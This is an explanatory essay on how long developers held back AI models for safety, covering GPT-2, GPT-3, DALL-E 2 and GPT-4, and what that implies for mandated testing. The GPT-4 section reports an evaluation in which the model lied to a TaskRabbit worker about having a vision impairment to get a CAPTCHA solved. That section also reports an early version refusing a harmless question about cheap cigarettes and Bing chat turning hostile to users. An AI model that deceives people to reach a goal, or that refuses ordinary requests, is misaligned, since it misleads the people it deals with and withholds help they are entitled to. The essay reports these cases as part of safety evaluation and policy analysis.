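# How long developers have held back AI models for safety, and what that says about mandated testing

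## What is a safety hold, and why does its length matter for regulation?

A safety hold is a period in which an AI developer keeps a model from the public, or stops training it, and gives safety as a reason. Developers have done this several times since 2019, when OpenAI delayed publishing the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had grown so much. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

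These decisions have become evidence in a dispute over mandated testing, which means safety tests or a waiting period that a law or a government requires before a developer may release or use a model. Shrivastava reports in *Speed to safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would regulate the most advanced models much like aircraft, with technical tests and audits, and would have the authorities block or reverse a release that fell short. Opponents answer that such a rule would keep useful tools from people who need them. The strength of that objection depends on how long the rule would delay a model. Mandated testing has a short record, so both sides look to cases where developers chose to wait.

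### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a large model on a vast amount of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The same rounds teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, so post-training can't be classed as only safety work or only product development.

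Developers also run capability tests, which measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping someone design a biochemical weapon. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model do harm or break its rules so that the developer can fix the faults they find. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that catch misuse, and checks on who holds an account. A launch also needs ordinary commercial work, such as setting up servers and building an app.

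Much of this can happen at the same time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most capable models, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities both during and immediately after training. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from different points in training, some with safety training and some without, and then the version it meant to release. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes building a similar practice into regulation. Before training, a firm would estimate what its model will be able to do at various stages, and the firm or a regulator would check those estimates against the real model during training.

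Other steps can't start until earlier ones finish. Post-training requires a pretrained model, and the final choice of safeguards requires test results. Anthropic, for example, decided which of its standard sets of safeguards to apply to Claude Sonnet 4.6 after running its evaluations. Tests on the finished version are the hardest to bring forward. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may change so much in that time that the testers examine something different from what the public gets. A developer can avoid that risk by freezing the model before testing, but it then loses the weeks that earlier testing would have saved.

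A developer can also use a staged release, giving out a model one size or one group of users at a time and watching for harm between stages. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) treats early, small-scale deployment as a source of evidence alongside formal tests. Before any outsider has access, the developer may already be using the model itself, which is called internal deployment. A model that is "on hold" for the public may therefore already be in use by the company's staff or chosen partners. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes tests for dangerous capabilities before internal deployment, so a rule based on that proposal could delay a company's own use of a model as well as its sales.

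### The invisible graveyard

The best-known argument against waiting comes from the economics of drug approval. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an incentive to approve drugs too late. As he puts it in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the agency can make two kinds of error. If it approves a bad drug, some of the victims have names, and newspapers write about them. If it fails to approve a good drug, people die as well, but they lie in an "invisible graveyard". Nobody can pick out the patients whom the missing drug would have saved, so nobody holds the agency to account for them, and its officials lean towards delay. (The phrase may not be his own: Truth on the Market's *Making Sure New Medicines Are Safe, Effective, and Approved Quickly* (2023) credits it to Bartley Madden, another advocate of faster approval.)

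*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the example of Henry Miller, who in the early 1980s headed the FDA team reviewing human insulin made with recombinant DNA. The team was ready to recommend approval four months after receiving the application, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

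Tabarrok adds that a bad approval tends to come to light because doctors and researchers keep watching the drug, while little more is usually learned about a drug the agency rejects. Still, speed isn't right in every case. Tabarrok cites calculations by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo of how large a chance of approving an ineffective drug a clinical trial should accept once the harm from the disease is considered. The usual standard is 2.5%. They arrived at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, where about 1% of patients with the most advanced stage survive five years, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the standard.

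Free-market writers have applied the same argument to AI. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a rule under which developers would have to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds with almost the whole argument, including the history of beta blockers, a class of heart medicine, and the term "invisible graveyard". The essay argues that because an AI model has so many uses, delaying one could hold back medical diagnosis, drug discovery and computer security all at once, and might do more harm than delaying a drug. Ginn, in *Washington Should Let America's AI Flourish*, calls broad federal pre-approval a disaster and objects that preemptive regulation focuses on visible risks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from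 bureaucratic control* (2026) makes the comparison with medicines in one sentence.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody knows what made models recently kept off the market over safety concerns too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. No one can say how long a hold will last if the conditions for ending it haven't been stated.

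The comparison with drugs has limits, and they do not all favour the same policy. Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would fit advanced AI badly in several respects. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argues for an FDA-like body in Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. She likens today's industry to the age of patent medicines because companies put powerful systems into public use with vague promises and no independent oversight. Tabarrok's point about correction can support either early release or caution. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when trouble appears, which favours releasing early and watching closely, but withdrawal would not undo a biological attack. A hold also usually ends, so it delays public access to a model rather than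 preventing it.

The harm from a delay also depends on what people use instead. In *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok reports an argument by the economist Casey Mulligan that people who cannot get a vaccine turn to substitutes, and that the delay does less harm if those substitutes work. During the pandemic, these substitutes were often closed schools and postponed medical appointments, which no one had tested in a trial. People who cannot get the newest AI model mostly use the previous one, so they lose the difference between the two. They may also turn to a rival's less-tested model.

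### Why the argument needs a number

The loss described by the "invisible graveyard" argument grows with the length of the delay. It is roughly the good that a new model would do each week beyond what existing models already do, multiplied by the number of weeks it is late. This loss must be weighed against the harm that the tests prevent. A testing rule may be justified if it delays release by ten days but not if it delays release by a year, even if the tests are identical, so the argument alone is not enough to judge a rule.

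*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes with the 10 to 15 months that, by its estimate, an AI model stays current. But the drug figure is the wrong measure of the delay regulation causes. It runs from discovery to registration with the FDA, so it includes laboratory work and trials, a good part of which a careful company would carry out without an agency. The essay gives a better measure when it discusses propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The European date gives some idea of when American patients could have had the drug.

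Losing six months of a model's 12-month life might be ruinous for a developer whose rivals face no such wait. But if a rule delayed every model by six months, their successors would also arrive six months late, so each model would still have its full 12 months. The loss would instead fall on users, who would get each model six months later than they otherwise would have.

People draw opposite conclusions from voluntary holds, which look like a good source for the missing number because they happened to real models and often have dates. An opponent of mandates can point to a long hold, usually the six months that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, and argue that testing takes half a year, so a mandate would be burdensome. A supporter can argue from the same hold that developers already do this work, so a mandate would add little.

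Both conclusions depend on further assumptions. The opponent has to assume that testing filled the whole period, that the model would otherwise have been ready at the start of it, and that the government's tests would be added to the developer's own. The supporter has to assume that the law would ask for no more than developers do now, that all of them do it, and that they would continue with a competitor close behind. There is a reason to doubt the first of these assumptions. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the code's 20 business days.

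The supporter's argument also raises a problem, because a rule that didn't change what developers do would cause no delay but would also prevent no harm. Its value would have to come either from slowing down developers who would otherwise have released sooner or from increasing public confidence, since independent testers can check a company's claims about its own model. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main benefits of outside testing.

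### Gap, testing time and delay

The claim that a company "spent four months on safety" could refer to three different lengths of time. The training-to-release gap is the time between the end of the model's main training run and its public release, whatever happened in between. The testing time is how long capability tests and red-teaming lasted. The delay caused by safety work is how much later the model came out than it would have without that work. Only this delay is relevant to the invisible graveyard argument, which holds that people die when regulation delays products that would have saved them.

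An invented company shows how far they can drift apart. Its main training run ends in week 0.

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Post-training, of which one week goes on teaching the model to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 to 14 | Capability tests and red-teaming on successive versions |
| 4 to 13 | Engineers prepare the servers and the app |
| 14 to 16 | The company builds a misuse filter to deal with a fault that the red team found |
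| 16 | Public release |

The training-to-release gap is 16 weeks, and the testing took 12. The delay is the time between when the company could have launched without the safety work and when it did launch. It is three weeks, because the servers weren't ready until week 13. The week of refusal training didn't add to the delay. Without it, post-training would have ended in week 9, but the company would still have had to wait for the servers. Reporting a 16-week wait "for safety" would overstate the delay more than fivefold.

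If only the date on which the servers are ready changes, the same safety work can cause a different delay. If they are ready in week 18, the model comes out that week and the safety work causes no delay. If they are ready in week 8, the company could have launched in week 9, as soon as a shorter post-training was over, so the safety work causes a delay of seven weeks.

The delay to a finished model cannot be longer than the training-to-release gap, so the gap sets an upper limit on the delay. Testing time does not, because a test that takes an afternoon can reveal a fault that takes two months to fix. A pause during the main training run has to be counted separately, because it happens before the gap begins. Testing may also delay another model, since engineers who spend 12 weeks on tests are not building the successor.

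Outsiders can sometimes work out the gap from two published dates. The delay also depends on a hypothetical third date, when the model would otherwise have been ready, which even the developer can at best estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the main gaps in evidence about AI development to a lack of public information, and notes that outsiders know little about how companies build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy their most advanced models.

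## What did OpenAI learn from releasing GPT-2 in stages over nine months?

GPT-2 was the first of these models to be held back for safety, and its delay is one of the easiest to measure. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 and published the full version on 5 November, a little under nine months later. It had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text, and did no further training to make it refuse harmful requests. It released the model as files for others to run on their own machines, so it had no app to build or servers to prepare. If OpenAI would otherwise have published the model alongside the paper describing it, safety concerns delayed GPT-2 by nearly the whole nine months, although testing took up much less of that time.

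### Four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. A user typed an opening and the model continued it, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

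OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and gave researchers a much smaller version to work with. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but set no date for releasing the full model.

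OpenAI revised its position and adopted what it called a staged release of GPT-2 only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Who had OpenAI's full model |
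|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | 23% | OpenAI and chosen partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | OpenAI and chosen partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Anyone |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some writing from that year uses those figures.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily each model size produced coherent text, how soon others were likely to match it, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model about as capable as the 355M version, so withholding that version would have provided little protection.

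### What the partners and the detectors found

OpenAI began sharing the two larger versions with outside researchers in May, and by August it had four named partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated news, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model by training it further on chosen material.

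Cornell's researchers asked people how credible they found the text from each size of the model. The 355M model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second increase made it more inclined to release the full model. It used the 774M model as the baseline because the public already had it. A developer who compares each version only with the last one could approve several small increases that add up to a large one. That risk was modest here, since the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model.

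An earlier result from Cornell looked more alarming, but it shows what a person can do with GPT-2, and the model alone would probably have done worse. A person generated the articles and periodically picked out some to show to readers, in imitation of a disinformation campaign. In one group, 72% of readers judged these articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774M version, it wrote that research of this kind made it more cautious about releasing language models generally.

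Detection made less progress. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Existing methods reached the low to mid-90s, and fine-tuning the language model lowered their accuracy further. By November the company had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI said this wasn't accurate enough to use without human judgment and other information about where a text came from.

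A detector with 95% accuracy isn't good enough when people write most of the text it checks. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It will flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be false alarms. A detector with 99.9% accuracy would flag 9,990 machine posts and only 990 human ones, but OpenAI had no detector close to that accurate when it released the full model.

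OpenAI also watched for misuse between releases, and in November it reported no strong evidence of any. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. But the Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the models could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

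The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. The hold may have prevented it, or GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to spammers for there to be much to prevent. Before November, OpenAI could only watch what people did with the smaller versions and with other groups' copies, and a successful fake account leaves little trace of the software behind it. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

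### Why the hold lasted nine months

The research doesn't explain why the staged release took nine months. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers ran Cornell's survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, on three separate dates because they were testing three sizes of the model. The first was 24 July 2019, with 125 people for each version of the story. This was more than five months after OpenAI had announced GPT-2 and only weeks before it released the 774M model. Readers rated the text in short sessions that fitted between releases, though the researchers also needed time to design the survey and analyse the answers, and OpenAI had to find partners and agree terms with them.

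OpenAI kept holding back the full model until November partly to show other developers how to run a staged release. It noted that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

In August OpenAI said it expected to release the full model in a few months, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model might change that schedule. A bad result could have made the wait longer, but OpenAI did not name any result that would have made it shorter.

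Some purposes of a staged release need time to pass. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, describes OpenAI as wanting time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. A developer can speed up the bias tests by hiring more people, but it can't speed up public adaptation or see in one week how people will misuse a model over three months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard time frame for staged releases and estimated that substantial research takes anywhere from several weeks to years.

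### The students who rebuilt GPT-2

OpenAI knew from the start that others could build the model themselves. In February it wrote that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. The value of holding the model back therefore depended on how long others took to catch up and whether they published what they built.

For six months, other developers mostly held back too. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and knew of no public release of a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided not to release the large GPT-2. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. The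 chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to releasing his own copy of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI was withholding. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 spent on cloud services, plus much more computing power that Google lent him for free. He intended to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

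He then decided against it. With help from OpenAI, he had also found that his model was much weaker than the original. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. His model's perplexity was 43.79 on the WikiText2 test, against 18.67 for OpenAI's, and 109.47 on LAMBADA, against 8.63. In *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that he doubted his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, although someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better one. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but small differences in how he set up the training were enough to spoil the result. A count of "replications" can therefore overstate how many groups had caught up.

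The stronger challenge came in August, soon after the 774M release, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and collected web pages much as OpenAI had described doing. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. Their copy achieved perplexities similar to the original's on most of the test datasets. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, and that two newcomers had now shown it wasn't.

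OpenAI held back its own full version for more than two months after that. The hold must have had little practical effect by then, since both people who wanted to misuse the model and people with good uses for it could download the Brown copy. Users had most to lose between February and May, when the only public model was 8% of the full size.

The hold also led the Brown students to build OpenWebText, an open substitute for the training data OpenAI didn't publish. In 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

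### Publicity, openness and precedent

Some researchers dismissed the February announcement as a publicity stunt. The press coverage gave that charge some basis. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of stories about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned whether it needed so much fanfare. His institute had used a staged release itself.

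Others cared more about the harm to open research. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), though he said he wasn't ready to claim that OpenAI had chosen wrongly. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for spotting text that the same models had written, so withholding them slowed work on defences more than it slowed copying.

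Cohen was partly right. In May OpenAI had published samples of text from all four sizes of GPT-2, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings, so researchers could build detectors without the full model. But they couldn't use those samples to find out what happened when somebody fine-tuned the full model or generated text in a different way, and both are ways of evading a detector. By November OpenAI held a position close to Cohen's. It gave help with detection as its reason for publishing the full model's code and weights, the learned values needed to run it.

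Outsiders could study the full model as OpenAI's partners instead of replicating it from scratch, but OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that auditors chosen this way may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should decide who gets access.

In the same magazine, The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI and rejected the comparison with older tools for faking media, such as Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, based his defence on later systems. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need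 many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create the first ones. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, didn't think staging had been particularly useful for a model that was so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent for later projects.

Clark's defence holds up better than the original fears. He returned to the subject in 2024, when he was working at Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes passages in which he still expects well-founded forecasts of AI risk to come true eventually, but thinks forecasters have a poor record of predicting when the harms will arrive, how widespread they will be and how severe. He calls this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy, and warns that governments rarely give back powers. He stands by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor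 AI's capabilities and social effects more systematically. Willison notes that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20 by 2024.

### From staged release to waiting lists

A developer can't take back a model once other people have downloaded its weights, and a plan to delay releasing them may fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

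OpenAI had already changed its approach with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It kept the weights on its own servers and, in June 2020, began letting selected developers send requests to the model over the internet, while others joined a waiting list. OpenAI now widened access by adding users instead of releasing larger versions of the model, and it could cut off anyone who abused the service. It said it chose this arrangement partly to control misuse, partly because the service would bring in money for research, and partly because few organisations could have run so large a model themselves. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries in November 2021, after about 17 months, and credited progress on safety, including models that followed instructions better and a free filter for harmful content.

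The waiting list for DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, lasted a much shorter time. OpenAI introduced the model to a small group in April 2022, began inviting a million people from the list in July, and opened it to everyone in late September, a little under six months after the start. It said it had used the time to learn from how people used the model and to strengthen its filters against sexual, violent and other prohibited images. OpenAI later also restricted its voice-cloning and video models to small groups of testers.

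These waiting lists are harder to interpret as delays than GPT-2's nine months. The first developers got GPT-3 in June 2020 and the last ones waited until November 2021, so the public didn't get access on a single date. A waiting list also lets a company add customers only as fast as it can add servers, so some of the 17 months may have been spent waiting for computing power. OpenAI's stated reasons don't show how much.

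## How much of the time between GPT-4's training and its release was safety work?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. When opponents of mandated testing cite an example of a long hold, they usually cite this one, but it is harder to interpret than GPT-2. OpenAI could have put GPT-2's files online the day it announced the model. GPT-4 needed more training before it was much use as an assistant, and OpenAI had to run it on servers for paying customers. Safety work therefore delayed the release by at most seven months.

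The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks. The date refers to the end of pretraining, since OpenAI kept fine-tuning GPT-4 for months afterwards.

### Six months or eight

OpenAI has given more than one figure for the time it spent on safety. In its launch post, it said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from red-teaming and from ChatGPT, the chatbot it had launched in late November. Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developer and users intend, which covers much more than refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI said that after the six months GPT-4 got more facts right, followed directions about style and tone more closely, and kept better to its rules.

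OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent eight months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before release. Eight months before the release was mid-July 2022, when GPT-4 was still in pretraining, so the figure can't cover only work on the pretrained model. OpenAI may have included tests of unfinished versions. It may also have rounded up, since it had been preparing GPT-4 for release since early August, a little under seven and a half months before the launch. In a later edition of the system card, OpenAI changed the eight months to six and added a footnote saying that some safety work, such as tests of earlier versions, had begun before those six months.

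How OpenAI used the six months matters more than whether the period lasted six months or eight. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told a reporter the day GPT-4 came out that the company had spent about six months after pretraining fine-tuning the model to be both safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). OpenAI's product page said the company spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", and a reader who saw only that page could easily take the whole period for safety testing.

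### Fifty experts and a final test

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50. They came from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that their backgrounds probably influenced which risks they looked for.

The experts had trouble getting the pretrained model to show the behaviour they wanted to study. OpenAI gave them GPT-4-early, a version it had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and other versions with safeguards still in development. Some post-training was therefore needed before red-teaming could be very useful.

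To study the risk from weapons, the testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines a set of questions. GPT-4 made the research faster, sometimes by several hours. But its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use, and the testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. One tester connected GPT-4 to a web search, a chemistry database and other tools, and used it to find chemicals for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug. When the tester tried to order one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address instead of a home address. The same method might find substitutes for a dangerous compound.

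OpenAI tested GPT-4 in rounds, using what testers found to retrain the model or change its safeguards before testing again. For example, after experts got early versions to explain how to make dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected more training data on refusing such requests. More testers could have shortened each round, but a new round couldn't start until OpenAI had retrained the model. This cycle of testing and retraining is the part of the safety work most likely to have taken extra time.

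OpenAI red-teamed the release version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch. It had already tested several similar versions, so the final test was partly a check on earlier results. Four days would have left little time to retrain the model if the test had found a serious new fault.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. ARC tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power and make copies of itself without human help. It connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up a language model on a new server, sending a deceptive email to a particular person and hiring people online.

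In one test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at the whole task of copying itself and gathering resources, but its tests had large gaps. ARC had access to several early versions of the model but not the release version, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. It also couldn't fine-tune the model for the task, which might have produced a different result. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the release version and do this fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. ARC called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of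 American Scientists, a US science policy organisation.

These limits make it harder to use GPT-4 as a guide to mandated testing. OpenAI could keep developing the model while ARC tested early versions, so ARC's work may not have delayed the release. A thorough test of the final version would have needed more time than there was between 10 and 14 March, so a regulator that required one might have delayed the release.

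### Teaching the model when to refuse

OpenAI shaped GPT-4's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. GPT-4 then produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted GPT-4 to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI told the rankers to favour refusals for certain kinds of request.

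Early versions of GPT-4 were too permissive in some ways and too strict in others. GPT-4-early would give advice on planning attacks, but an early version refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes because they are harmful. A later version warned about the health risks and then suggested tobacco shops and duty-free stores.

To correct both faults, OpenAI gave a copy of GPT-4 a written list of categories, such as a clear refusal, an evasive refusal and a harmful answer, and had it classify each of the model's responses. The training then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that OpenAI knew were safe. OpenAI also used its models to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart.

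Training that stops a model from refusing ordinary questions also makes it a better product, so even this part of the post-training wasn't purely safety work.

OpenAI's filtering and monitoring probably added less to the wait. The company had removed some sexual material from the training data before pretraining, so that work was over by August. It also trained programs to detect misuse by customers and employed reviewers to respond with penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. A separate team could prepare this monitoring while others were still fine-tuning the model.

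### What the work achieved

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its previous model, to comply with requests for disallowed content, and that it followed the company's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic answers 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

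These are large improvements, but they don't measure what the months between August and March achieved. Measuring that would require comparing the release version with GPT-4-early on the same requests. GPT-3.5 was an earlier model with its own safety training, so the difference between it and GPT-4 combines the effects of better pretraining, ordinary post-training and the extra safety work. OpenAI did publish examples in which GPT-4-early gave harmful answers and the release version refused, but it chose them by hand.

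GPT-4 also became more useful. OpenAI showed people answers from both models to 5,214 real requests without saying which model wrote which, and they preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. Users could still get harmful answers from it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the release to Kahn by asking, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He cited the safeguards, the monitoring, the terms of use and the better test results, but gave no score that GPT-4 had to reach before OpenAI would release it.

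### Was a finished model waiting?

Some people take the six months to mean that GPT-4 was ready in the autumn of 2022 and OpenAI then held it back for testing. Others think OpenAI needed most of that time to turn a pretrained model into a product, with red-teaming happening at the same time.

There is some evidence that OpenAI could have released GPT-4 sooner but waited. GPT-4-early could already follow instructions well enough for outside experts to work with it. Before the launch, OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and OpenAI said it had a "great impact" on that work. It would presumably have been useful to some customers too. OpenAI also said it was taking its time because it worried about a race between developers, a reason unrelated to finishing the product.

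OpenAI has not said when GPT-4-early was ready or when its staff began using the model. Internal use is also weak evidence that GPT-4 was ready for general release, because employees who know a model's faults can check its answers in ways that many members of the public would not.

The pretrained model was not ready to be used as an assistant. According to OpenAI, it needed carefully written prompts "to even know that it should answer the questions". OpenAI had sold GPT-3 to developers in 2020 with no instruction training, so it could have offered GPT-4 in the same form. But by 2022 its customers were used to models that followed instructions, and a more capable model that often failed to answer would have been a strange replacement.

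The timing of ChatGPT's launch is more evidence that GPT-4 was unfinished. Lowe told Kahn that some of the feedback used to refine GPT-4 came from ChatGPT users. ChatGPT opened to the public in late November, so OpenAI must have gathered that feedback in the three and a half months before GPT-4's release. A GPT-4 launched in October would have been a different and probably worse product.

OpenAI also launched ChatGPT with a version of GPT-3.5, although it had finished pretraining GPT-4 more than three months earlier. It may have held GPT-4 back for safety, but the model may also have been unfinished, or OpenAI may have lacked the computing power to run it for millions of people. The last explanation is plausible because even in March, OpenAI offered GPT-4 only to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a usage cap, and to developers from a waiting list. It expected to be "severely capacity constrained",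 so it might have had to wait for more servers whatever its testers found.

### GPT-4 in Bing

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Microsoft opened a chat feature in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of users on 7 February, and confirmed on 14 March that the feature had been running on a version of GPT-4 customised for search. Microsoft had agreed a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January and had begun building OpenAI's technology into its products (Fortune, 2023).

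Bing chat is the best evidence that OpenAI could have released some version of GPT-4 earlier. People with no part in OpenAI's testing began using the model through Microsoft's product on 7 February, five weeks before OpenAI released it, so the hold ended earlier for them.

Bing chat's behaviour also gave OpenAI a reason to keep working. The chatbot became hostile to some users in long conversations, and within two weeks Microsoft had limited the length of conversations. This showed that GPT-4 could be built into a working product and still behave badly. It doesn't show how OpenAI's version would have performed in February, because Microsoft had adapted the model and added its own instructions. If OpenAI used the five weeks to prevent similar behaviour in ChatGPT, it was improving both safety and the product, since few customers would pay for an assistant that insulted them.

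### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up competition between AI developers, which might lead them to lower their safety standards and build dangerous systems sooner. It gave this "acceleration risk" as one reason it had spent so long on safety before the launch.

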